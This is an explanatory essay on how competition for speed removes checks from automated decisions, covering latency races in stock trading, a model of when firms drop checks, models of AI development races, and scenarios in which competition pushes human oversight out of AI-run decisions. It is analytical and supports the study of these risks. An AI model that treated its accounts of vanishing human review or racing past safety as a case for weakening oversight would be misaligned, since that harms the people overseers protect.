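# How competition for speed removes checks from automated decisions, and whether slowing the race restores them

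## What is a latency race, and how much is it worth to win one?

Latency is the time between an event and a system's completed response to it. In a latency race, the reward goes to whoever responds first, however small the lead. The races economists know best are on stock exchanges, where computers compete to trade at a price that has just gone out of date. The winner's lead is often no more than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

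These contests matter for the supervision of automated systems because checking takes time. An oversight layer is any step, human or automatic, that can stop, change or reverse a system's action. A trading firm that inspects each order before sending it responds slightly later than a rival that does not, and when only the first response earns anything, the firm can lose the whole reward. Software agents, weapons, cyber defences and AI services that compete on quick answers may face similar pressure. The pressure is easiest to see in trading, because an exchange can time-stamp every message to the microsecond (a millionth of a second) or better.

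High-frequency trading firms run computers that place, change and cancel thousands of orders a second with little or no human intervention. A small group of these firms accounted for about 70% of US share trading in 2009, according to an industry estimate in the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). Latency, meaning how fast a firm can get an order executed, decides who wins a race, whether the firm then holds the shares for a second or a month. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) distinguishes "low-latency" from "high-frequency", which describes how fast a firm turns over its capital.

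### How an exchange decides who trades

Most shares trade through a limit order book, a list of standing offers that the exchange's computer keeps for each share. A limit order names a share, a quantity, a direction (buy or sell) and the worst price its sender will accept. It trades with any matching offers already on the list, and whatever is left over joins the list as a resting quote. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2020), a study published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives an example. Suppose the list holds 100 shares for sale at 12.34 and another 200 at 12.35. An order to buy 600 at up to 12.35 takes the 100, then the 200, and the remaining 300 stay on the list as a new offer to buy at 12.35. When several resting quotes could fill an order, the one with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the oldest does.

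The matching engine, the part of the system that applies these rules, handles all messages about a given share one at a time, in the order it receives them. The rule is left over from trading floors, where it did little harm because nobody could tell which of two people shouting at the same moment was a microsecond ahead. A computer can detect that difference, and the trader whose message arrives first takes everything on offer.

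Many resting quotes belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. The spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is a basic measure of what trading costs everybody else. A market maker who buys at 99 pence and sells at 101 makes a steady profit as long as customers arrive on both sides and the share stays worth about 100. But a quote stays open until its owner withdraws it, even if the price has moved elsewhere. When futures on the S&P 500 index jump in Chicago, every fund and share that normally moves with the index is mispriced wherever it trades. A single US share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one leaves outdated quotes on all the others.

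### One race, step by step

The market maker above is offering 1,000 shares in London at 101 pence when news from another market makes the share worth 103. The computers of the market maker and four rival firms receive the news at almost the same moment. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the quote. Each rival sends an order to buy at 101, marked "immediate or cancel", meaning the exchange must fill it at once or discard it. The five messages reach the exchange within a few microseconds of one another.

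If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker loses nothing and the four rivals receive notices that their orders have expired. If a rival's order arrives first, that rival buys 1,000 shares at 101 pence each when they are worth 103, a gain of £20. The market maker loses £20 and receives a "too late to cancel" error message, and the three slower rivals get nothing. If all five firms are equally fast, the market maker's cancellation arrives first one time in five.

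Profiting by trading at an out-of-date price before whoever posted it can change it is called latency arbitrage, or "sniping" in traders' slang. It requires no secret information, since all five firms knew the same thing at the same time. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in 2015 that the profit comes from the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and processes requests one at a time, so somebody always comes first even when everybody reacts at once with identical machines. Giving them all faster machines would not change that. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to invest in speed to avoid losing out, but once all have done so, they all bear the expense and investors pay for the sniping through wider spreads.

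The revised version of the London study, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), sets out how that cost reaches investors. A market maker breaks even when

λ_invest × s/2 = (λ_public + λ_private) × L(s/2)

Here s is the spread, and the market maker earns half of it from each ordinary investor who trades. λ_invest is the rate at which those investors arrive. λ_public is the rate of price jumps that everyone sees, which set off races, and λ_private is the rate of jumps that only a better-informed trader knows about. L is the expected loss when the price jumps before the market maker cancels its quote. A fast market maker will sometimes cancel in time, but the equation still counts the full loss because the firm could have used its speed for sniping instead, and it will quote only if quoting earns at least as much. If the races disappeared, the λ_public term would drop out and a narrower spread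 would cover the market maker's losses.

### Colocation and the price of distance

Part of any firm's latency comes from distance. The Chicago Fed estimates a delay of one millisecond (a thousandth of a second) for each 100 miles between a firm's server and the matching engine. Exchanges therefore sell colocation, which lets a trading firm put its server in or beside the exchange's data centre. Firms also lease microwave links, since signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre, and move their trading programs from software onto specialised chips. They pay for direct data feeds as well. In a 2015–2016 sample that *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites, subscribers to the consolidated US price feed saw a new quote about 1,128 microseconds after the exchange emitted it, compared with tens of microseconds for firms with a direct feed. The consolidated feed has sped up since.

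Firms spend this money to be faster than their rivals, so a firm that halves its latency while its rivals do the same gains no advantage. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* relays the observation that traders would rather have a channel that is faster than everyone else's, even if it occasionally fails, than a dependable one.

Races have also spread beyond shares. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first and second trades in a form of arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, most of the volume in one common variant moved from delays of 70 to 80 milliseconds to delays under 10, barely enough time for one message to reach the exchange and return. According to the study, competition probably drove the change, since profit per trade was falling over the same period.

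### Where an order can be checked

An order passes several points where it could be stopped. The first is inside the trading firm, where a well-built algorithm has built-in limits on price and quantity. The second is the broker. Many trading firms are not members of the clearinghouse, the body that settles trades and guarantees payment, so they trade through a member that is financially responsible for their trades. That member can set its own limits and refuse any order outside them.

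At the exchange, the order enters a gateway, a computer in front of the matching engine. According to Aquilina and colleagues, the London gateways confirm that the message has a valid length and sensible fields, test whether the order would breach the sender's risk limit, and look for "fat finger" errors such as three extra zeros. The order goes on to a sequencer only after these checks. The sequencer collects messages from all the gateways into a single queue, which feeds the matching engine.

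Every check up to this point is a blocking check, which must finish before the action takes effect and so adds latency. A pre-trade risk check is a blocking check on an order's price, size or credit before the order reaches the exchange. After-the-fact checks run while or after the action takes effect, so they add no latency. For example, some clearinghouses report trades to the broker in nearly real time, and the broker can then decide whether to let the customer keep trading. Some exchanges will also cancel a trade that was clearly a mistake.

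An after-the-fact check doesn't slow a firm down in a race, but it can only limit damage that has begun. The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm where, in 2003, an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm became insolvent in 16 seconds and took 47 minutes to find out.

Blocking checks at the exchange's gateway apply to everyone's orders, so they delay every firm and leave their ranking by speed roughly unchanged. A limit inside one firm, or at its broker, delays only that firm, so some firms looked for ways around their brokers' limits.

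### What the London messages showed

Until recently nobody could count these races. The data that exchanges publish record only changes to the order book, so they leave out failed attempts, such as orders that expired and cancellations that came too late. A researcher can see a trade but not that four other firms tried to get it. However, the exchange sends each loser an error message, and Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill realized that a full record of messages to and from the exchange would also show who lost. The Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain such a record from the London Stock Exchange, covering all shares in the FTSE 350 index (the 350 largest British listed companies) on 43 trading days between August and October 2015. It contained about 2.2 billion messages, time-stamped at the outer edge of the exchange's system.

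Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price on the same side, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and all of it happened "at the same time". No two events are simultaneous if the clock is precise enough, so they treated messages as simultaneous when the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. To set the time window, they added the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they ever observed from a trading firm, 29 microseconds, and capped the total at 500 microseconds. A second message that arrived within that window had to be a response to the same news rather than to the first message.

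On this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two on the same side would have fallen within 200 microseconds of each other between one and two times a day, so chance explains almost none of these races. The gap between the first success and the first failure was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the outer wall lost because its gateway happened to take slightly longer. The races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day, and about 22% of the day's trading volume took place in that time.

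A check that took ten microseconds, on one firm's side only, would therefore have turned many of that firm's narrowest wins into losses.

Few firms could compete at this level. The top six won 82% of races and accounted for 87% of losses, as one would expect if the same fast firms enter nearly every race and small differences decide the outcome. Snipers won about 90% of races, and in the rest the quote's owner cancelled in time. A sniper that loses a race only misses a profit, but the owner of a stale quote loses money when a sniper wins. In 58% of race volume, that owner was outside the top six. Four of the top six took about five times as much volume in races as they provided through their own quotes.

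A single win is worth very little. The average race was worth about £2, or half a tick. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. About a fifth of races had lost money a second later. The profits add up because there are so many races. Race profits in FTSE 100 shares came to about £106,000 a day on this one exchange. The leading firm won 21% of races, so if its races were of average value, it made about £22,000 a day there.

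Profits from races amounted to 0.42 basis points of all trading (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent), or £41,900 for every £1 billion traded. They amounted to 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. The average investor paid a little over 3 basis points to trade, as measured by the effective spread, the distance between the price paid and the midpoint of the market. Dividing 0.53 by that spread gives the study's best-known result, that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity (the cost of trading immediately) by about 17%. This result comes from the break-even equation above, not from an experiment that stopped the races.

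The estimates depend heavily on what counts as simultaneous, as Aquilina and colleagues show by varying the definition:

| What counts as a race | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of FTSE 350 trading volume | Saving in cost of liquidity without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 537 | 21% | 17% |
| Two or more participants within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% |
| Three or more participants, main time window | 229 | 12% | 10% |
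| Two or more participants within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 28% |
| Two or more participants within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% |

The longer windows include slower firms that were still competing for the same quote, but also more traders who were responding to something else.

### From London to five billion dollars

Race profits in London rose and fell with trading volume, which alone explained 81% of their day-to-day variation. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimated profits elsewhere by multiplying trading volume by the rate of 0.42 basis points. This gave about £60 million a year for British trading as a whole. Applied to the volumes that exchanges around the world report to their trade federation, the same rate gave $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion across the alternative definitions. For 2020, a year of very heavy trading, a version that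 also allowed for volatility gave $7 billion.

About 58% of the 2018 total comes from three American exchange groups, where the study observed no races. US trading is spread over far more venues than British trading, which could make the true rate higher or lower. The volumes reported by some exchanges include opening and closing auctions, where sniping does not occur. The total also omits private off-exchange venues, where sniping does occur, and futures, bonds, currencies and options. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge these limits and rightly offer the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022.

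The trading firms disputed the extrapolation and much else. FIA EPTA, a European association of 28 firms that trade their own money, made seven objections in its reply, *FCA Occasional Paper “Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading ‘Arms Race’”* (2020). The most serious is that in about 70% of the supposed races the owner of the quote never tried to cancel it, and so may have been content to trade. Counting only the remaining races and leaving out closing auctions, FIA EPTA estimated the British total at £13.5 million a year. Also applying a 50-microsecond window lowered its estimate to £3.1 million.

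Aquilina and colleagues reasonably answer the point about cancellations by suggesting that slower market makers do not try to cancel because the exchange has already notified them that the quote is gone by the time their systems register the news. Consistent with this, firms outside the top six lost 1.93 basis points on quotes taken in races and earned a small profit on quotes taken at other times. When the window is stretched to 3 milliseconds, races that include an attempt to cancel come to about 85% of the original count. FIA EPTA's filter thus removes many of the cases in which slow firms lost money to fast ones. These market makers may regard sniping as an ordinary business expense, but they would still have to recover it from customers.

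The association, FIA EPTA, has stronger objections on other points. The data are from 2015, when the parties to a trade heard of it before everyone else, which triggered some races. The exchange has since changed its systems to remove that head start. London also handled only about 2.6% of the world's electronic share trading. FIA EPTA also objects to valuing a win at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, because nobody can trade at that price. Aquilina and colleagues reply that a sniper need not pay the spread again to get out of a position, since many snipers also post quotes and the next opportunity is as likely to be a sale as a purchase.

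### Did fast trading make markets cheaper?

Defenders of fast trading argue more broadly that automation made trading cheaper for everyone, and much of the evidence supports them. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange replaced quotes that its floor specialists updated by hand with automatic ones. It switched a few stocks at a time, which let researchers compare stocks that had switched with those that had not. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that spreads narrowed, especially for large companies, and that market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

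A later test comes from Stockholm, where the exchange began selling a faster grade of colocation in September 2012. In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues found that market makers were the main buyers. Spreads fell by 2.0%, from an average of 420 kronor to 412 on a trade of 500,000 kronor, and the quantity on offer at the best prices rose by 8%. A faster market maker can withdraw a stale quote sooner, so it can risk offering better prices.

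But speed also helps snipers, so a faster exchange can widen spreads. In Menkveld and Zoican's model (*Need for Speed?*, 2014), spreads widen because a faster exchange makes a market maker's quote more likely to meet a sniper and less likely to meet an ordinary customer. They found support for this in another speed upgrade by the same exchange group. As *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarizes, a faster exchange widens the spread only when news arrives often compared with ordinary customers. The benefits of speed are also shared unequally. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (2026), examined 11,724 large orders on European markets in May 2013. On orders for their own account, brokers with colocated servers paid about 6 basis points less than brokers without them, but their customers' orders showed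 no such saving.

Both sides can be right, because they are largely talking about different periods. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. The case for that change is strong, and much stronger than the case for cutting the last few microseconds. Spreads, depth and execution costs measure market quality, which can improve whether firms check their orders more or less carefully.

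### Being first, doing more and releasing sooner

"Speed" covers at least three commercial pressures, and only one of them produces a latency race.

In a latency race, the pressure is to act first. The reward depends on the order in which competitors act, so the delay on each action matters. The pressure to handle more work per hour is different. A company that processes insurance claims by machine wants a high volume, but it does not lose a claim to a competitor because a reviewer spent ten minutes on it. If review holds up the work, the company can hire a second reviewer. That would not help in a latency race, because each review would still take just as long. Exchanges treat their own checks as a volume problem. They keep the checks and run many gateways in parallel so that inspecting orders does not hold up the matching engine.

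Both pressures apply when work arrives in bursts. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) studies more than a year of price messages for a stock-index future on the Chicago exchange CME. In a burst, the exchange sends messages about 7.5 microseconds apart. A trading system that takes longer than that to process each message builds up a queue, and the delay grows faster than the processing time. In simulations on the real message stream, the slowest 1% of responses took at least twice as long as the task itself when the task needed 16 microseconds, and at least four to five times as long when it needed 32. An extra check that pushes a system past the threshold can therefore add far more delay than its own running time. Splitting the task among several processors removes much of the queue but adds a small delay to every message, which makes the system slightly slower when the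 market is quiet.

Pressure to release a product sooner plays out over weeks or months and affects tests that a developer runs once for each version. Cutting those tests short does not make any single action faster, so a rushed trading program can still lose races to a thoroughly tested one. But in a hurried release, as in a latency race, only the firm that stops to check is delayed, and a rival that skips the check may reach the customer first.

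## When does it pay to drop a check?

A firm that drops a check wins more races and takes on more risk. Whether that is a good bargain for the firm depends on how many more races it wins, what they are worth, and how much of any disaster it would have to pay for itself. A simple model puts these together. A firm that cares only about profit drops a check when

(q′ − q)V > p × s × L

Here q is the firm's chance of winning a race with the check, q′ is its chance without the check, and V is the prize. In any one race, p is the chance that the check would have stopped a disaster. L is the total loss from such a disaster, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the firm rather than on customers, creditors or bystanders. The left side is the firm's gain per race from being faster, and the right side is its expected loss.

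The numbers in this example are invented, although the £2 prize for winning a race is close to the average value of a race in London. Suppose a firm wins 50% of its races with the check and 90% without it. Once in ten million races, the check would stop a disaster that costs £10 million, of which the firm would pay 30%. Dropping the check gains the firm 0.4 × £2 = £0.80 per race. The expected loss is £1.00 per race, but the firm bears only £0.30 of it, so it drops the check even though the total expected loss exceeds its gain.

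Over ten million races, the firm wins four million more than it otherwise would, which earns it £8 million. On average it also causes one disaster, pays £3 million of the cost and leaves £7 million to other people. The £8 million is not a gain to the economy as a whole, because the firm's rival would have won those four million races.

### Why the rival drops its check too

Suppose there are two such firms and they are equally fast. If both keep the check, or both drop it, each wins half the races. If only one drops it, that firm wins 90% and the other 10%. The table shows a firm's expected profit per race after its own share of any disaster:

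| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | £1.00 | £0.20 |
| Firm drops the check | £1.50 | £0.70 |

Dropping the check earns a firm £0.50 more whatever its rival does, so both drop it. Each then makes £0.70, instead of the £1.00 it would make if both kept the check. Neither wins more often than before, both bear a new risk, and other people face expected losses of £1.40 per race. A firm that restored its check alone would make only £0.20. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that makes trading firms overspend on speed, except that here part of the loss falls on people outside the race.

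The model assumes that a check's only drawback is the time it takes, that an unchecked firm runs the same risk whether it wins or loses, and that firms know how likely a disaster is. The last assumption is the least realistic. To be 95% sure that disasters happen less than once in ten million races, a firm would need about 30 million races without one. A firm that has run a million races without a disaster has learned very little about whether its check is worth keeping, but it may well feel reassured. If it comes to believe the risk is one in a hundred million, its estimated cost falls from £0.30 to £0.03.

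### Changing one term at a time

Several changes could make the firm keep its check, and one obvious change does nothing:

| Change | Gain from dropping the check | Firm's expected loss | Does dropping it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0.80 | £0.30 | Yes |
| The firm pays the whole loss (s = 1) | £0.80 | £1.00 | No |
| The check becomes ten times faster (q′ = 0.54) | £0.08 | £0.30 | No |
| The law requires every firm to run the check | £0.80 | £0.30 plus the expected penalty | Only if the expected penalty is under £0.50 |
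| The exchange delays every order equally | £0.80 | £0.30 | Yes |
| The exchange ignores small leads | Under £0.01 | £0.30 | No |

With these numbers, liability gives the firm reason to keep the check once it bears more than 80% of the loss. But no firm can pay out more than it has. One with £3 million in capital pays at most 30% of a £10 million loss, whatever its legal liability. The model therefore predicts that liability will protect checks best where the firm, or someone who answers for it, such as a broker, has substantial capital.

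A firm loses fewer races with a faster check. The figure of 0.54 is based on the assumption that making the check ten times faster saves nine-tenths of the lost wins, but this need not be true when races are close. In London, the winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 microseconds. With leads that small, cutting a check from 1,000 microseconds to 100 would save almost none of the lost wins, while cutting it from 10 to 1 would save most of them. The model thus predicts that firms will keep checks that are fast compared with the usual lead. A check can also stop being worth keeping without getting slower, because leads have shrunk.

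If the law makes both firms run the check, each earns £1.00 per race instead of £0.70, so both benefit from the rule as long as both obey it. Each could still make an extra £0.50 per race by skipping the check. If inspectors catch one violation in a million, the fine has to exceed £500,000 to deter this. Firms that comply can still gain by running the check faster than their rivals, so a mandate should lead firms to compete on how fast they can run it.

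Delaying every order equally changes neither q nor q′, because the unchecked order still arrives first. The delay helps only if a firm can use it, for example by sending an order at once, checking it during the delay and withdrawing it if something is wrong.

A firm gains much less from dropping the check if the exchange treats orders that arrive close together as simultaneous. Suppose the exchange collects orders for 100 milliseconds at a time and the check takes one millisecond. The check then makes a firm late only when the news breaks in the last millisecond of the interval, or about one time in a hundred, so the gain from dropping it falls from 80 pence to 0.8 pence. Regulators and exchanges have tried versions of the last three changes in the table, so later sections can compare these predictions with what happened.

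### Five things that can happen to a check

A firm racing its competitors can reduce the delay a check causes by removing the check, making it less thorough, postponing it, handing it to someone else or speeding it up. In all but the first case, the firm can truthfully say that its actions are subject to a check, although the protection may be very different.

A firm thins a check by inspecting fewer actions or fewer features of each one. Suppose a simple limit on order size takes a tenth as long as the full check and would stop half the disasters. In the example above, that limit costs the firm £0.08 per race and saves it £0.15, so it is worth keeping. The rest of the check costs £0.72 and also saves £0.15, so the firm drops it. Crude limits are therefore likely to survive competition better than careful examination.

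Postponing a blocking check until after the action can still make a mistake much cheaper. For example, a monitor that halts a runaway program early enough to cut the loss from £10 million to £1 million removes nine-tenths of the expected cost and adds no latency. Postponing the check makes sense when damage builds up gradually or is reversible, but not when the first action does all the harm or the monitor reacts too late, as at the American firm that went bankrupt in 16 seconds.

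The effect of handing a check to someone else depends on who receives it. If an exchange takes it over, as with the gateway checks in London, no firm has a reason to avoid it. If a firm leaves the check to its customers, they may lack the information and time to do it. A firm can make a check faster without losing any protection, for instance by moving the same rule from software onto a chip. But replacing a person with an automatic reviewer may change which mistakes get caught.

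Companies can drop a check entirely even without a race. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies whose staff at first review an AI system's output carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the companies end the reviews for efficiency. In the model's terms, their estimate of p has fallen. They may be right, but a long period without errors is weak evidence about rare disasters.

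### Races to build AI

Researchers have studied a similar trade-off in the race to develop advanced AI. Speed there means how soon a developer finishes a system, so this work is more informative about skipped tests than about checks on individual actions.

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the result is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The "enmity" e runs from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers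 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With µ = 2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), two teams both choose full safety and there is no disaster. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

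In the two-team example, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. The probability of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if each also learns its rival's. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay in front. The danger is greatest when µ is near zero, because capability then hardly matters and the team that takes the most risk wins. In the only equilibrium, no team takes precautions. A latency race between firms with almost identical machines is close to that case.

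*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Players who ignore safety move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a personal setback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won £2, but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by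 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group.

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, with 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other groups. This was expensive in the 90% group, where two players who always chose Safe could expect about £1.18 each over an average game of nine rounds, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about £0.14 each.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper suggests. They had predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held up. The researchers then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In one analysis, being a step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen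 Safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). A simpler analysis, if anything, suggested the opposite.

Imitation has better support. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, or 1.8 times in a more detailed analysis. The estimate fell to 1.3 times, and just missed statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether rivalry itself made anyone less careful. But if people do copy their rivals, they may also copy restraint, which is slightly better news than the two-firm example, where each firm drops its check whatever the other does.

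Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two motives for haste that appear in the inequality: the prize for getting ahead and the fact that others bear much of the risk. In Gan's model, three AI labs pass through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Each keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

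Under the main assumptions, labs that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint profits would stretch it to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6%. Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of that gap, even if labs still ignore two-thirds of the hazard. If labs must first count all the hazard from their own research, that closes 61% of the gap, and removing the prize then closes the other 39%. The order matters because the prize and the ignored hazard each magnify the other's effect. Similarly, a trading firm that bears 30% of a loss behaves as if it bore the whole loss and the prize were more than three times as large.

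In Gan's model, delaying every lab by a month doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, which also supports the prediction about equal delays. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only a little, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 27% of the amount it would fall if all three slowed. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the probability only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder.

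These percentages depend on the assumptions behind them. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the importance of arriving early at the level that makes labs spend half their computing power on research, which all but guarantees that the prize will look important. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the prize explains 44% of the gap, averaged over the two orders, compared with 65% in the main case. The finding that both motives matter is more reliable than any estimate of their relative size.

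### Will competition push people out of decisions?

Some researchers expect the same pressure to remove people from most important decisions. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells a story in which companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies complete deals fastest and increasingly trade with one another, until they find it a waste of time to wait for banks run by people. The outcome is the same when Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves. Stopping one company or one AI system would change little, because competition favours faster processes whoever runs them.

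Hendrycks makes a related argument from natural selection. It applies wherever AI systems vary, new systems resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Checks can disappear without anyone deciding they are not worth keeping, because companies that keep slow checks lose business and the companies without them survive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, and that AI systems' work will become too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise. It also predicts that companies which profit from automation will use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. In terms of the inequality, competition would raise the gain from dropping a check, while political influence would keep down the share of the loss that companies have to bear.

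These are arguments and scenarios, not measurements, and Hendrycks describes the story of the vanishing reviews as fictional and speculative. They also tend to rely on the assumption that delay is always a competitive disadvantage, which is not true of work such as processing insurance claims. And if a human reviewer never catches a mistake that an automatic check would miss, removing the reviewer reduces safety only a little. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on how many decisions are subject to competition for speed and how much human review contributes.

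Keeping a person involved does not guarantee a useful check. Critch describes two countries with systems that monitor for an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people watch the screens under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. In both versions, a false alarm starts a catastrophic war.

The main reply is that carelessness is often bad for business. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain that customers who can recognize an unsafe product will avoid it or pay less for it, and that failures also bring lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation. Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that law, regulation and the market make these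 companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Being first may also be worth less than it seems, since later entrants can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds to the race game a chance that customers discover a developer's carelessness and refuse its product. In the trading example, a 28% chance of forfeiting each win would be enough to stop a firm from dropping its check while its rival kept one. This protection is largely missing on an exchange, because a market maker cannot refuse to trade with a careless firm, whereas customers of a company that sells AI services can leave.

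Those customers can act only on what they know, and Askell and colleagues doubt that existing incentives are strong enough for AI. Buyers, and often developers themselves, find it hard to tell how safe a complex system is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large disaster could cost more than the company can pay. They conclude that developers may have to cooperate to keep standards up. Their paper therefore supports part of the worry that competition removes checks, though it also gives reasons to doubt it.

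Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like those of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out the people who would oppose it. Workers, voters and governments react to what they expect AI to do, and their resistance could slow or redirect the trend. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and expect economic pressure to weaken it. Jedlička cites social theory and historical analogies, which show that people can change the course of a technology but not how quickly they would do so. The timing matters because a rule adopted after a disaster can restore a check for every competitor at once, but only if the damage was small enough to recover from.

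## Did trading firms drop risk checks to gain speed?

Some American stockbrokers sold customers a route to the exchange that skipped the broker's risk checks, until regulators banned the practice. Speed was one of its main attractions, which makes it the most direct evidence that trading firms will give up a check to save time. The Chicago Fed also found in interviews that firms cut back the checks inside their own systems. Checks were missing in the trading disasters at MF Global in 2008 and Knight Capital in 2012 too, but the pursuit of speed only partly explains the first and may have had nothing to do with the second.

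### Trading on a broker's membership

A trading firm that doesn't belong to a stock exchange has to use the membership of a broker that does, and each order carries that broker's identifying code. Normally the broker's computers check the order first. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), defines sponsored access as an arrangement in which orders bypass those computers and go straight to the exchange. The broker can still require checks along the way, but with "naked" or "unfiltered" access it requires none. The SEC understood that some brokers simply accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

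Customers wanted naked access for its speed, as the Chicago Fed explained in its 2010 letter. Sang Lee of Aite Group, a Boston consultancy, gives typical latencies from around the end of 2009 in Lee's article *Land of Sponsored Access*:

| Route to the exchange | Broker's checks before the trade | Typical latency in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Through the broker's own systems | Yes | 4,000 to 8,000 |
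| Sponsored access with filters, from a colocated server | Yes | 550 to 750 |
| Naked access | No | 250 to 350 |

The checks took 5 to 10 microseconds each and about 125 microseconds in total on average, so they explain only part of the gap between the last two routes. But in London in 2015, half of all races had a margin of 46 microseconds or less. If American races were similarly close, a firm delayed by 125 microseconds would have lost most of the races it could otherwise have won.

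The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code. A customer with naked access therefore kept the whole benefit of being faster, while the broker had to cover any loss the customer couldn't pay, so the customer's share of the loss, s in the model, could be small. Brokers had a competitive reason to accept this risk, because a broker that insisted on filters had to charge more. Spicer's Reuters story *“Naked access” now 38 pct of U.S. trading* (2009) names Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial as brokers that provided naked access, and JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs as larger ones that did not. In its statement *“Naked” Sponsored Access*, Goldman Sachs supported compulsory checks, which would also have removed its rivals' advantage.

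### How common was naked access?

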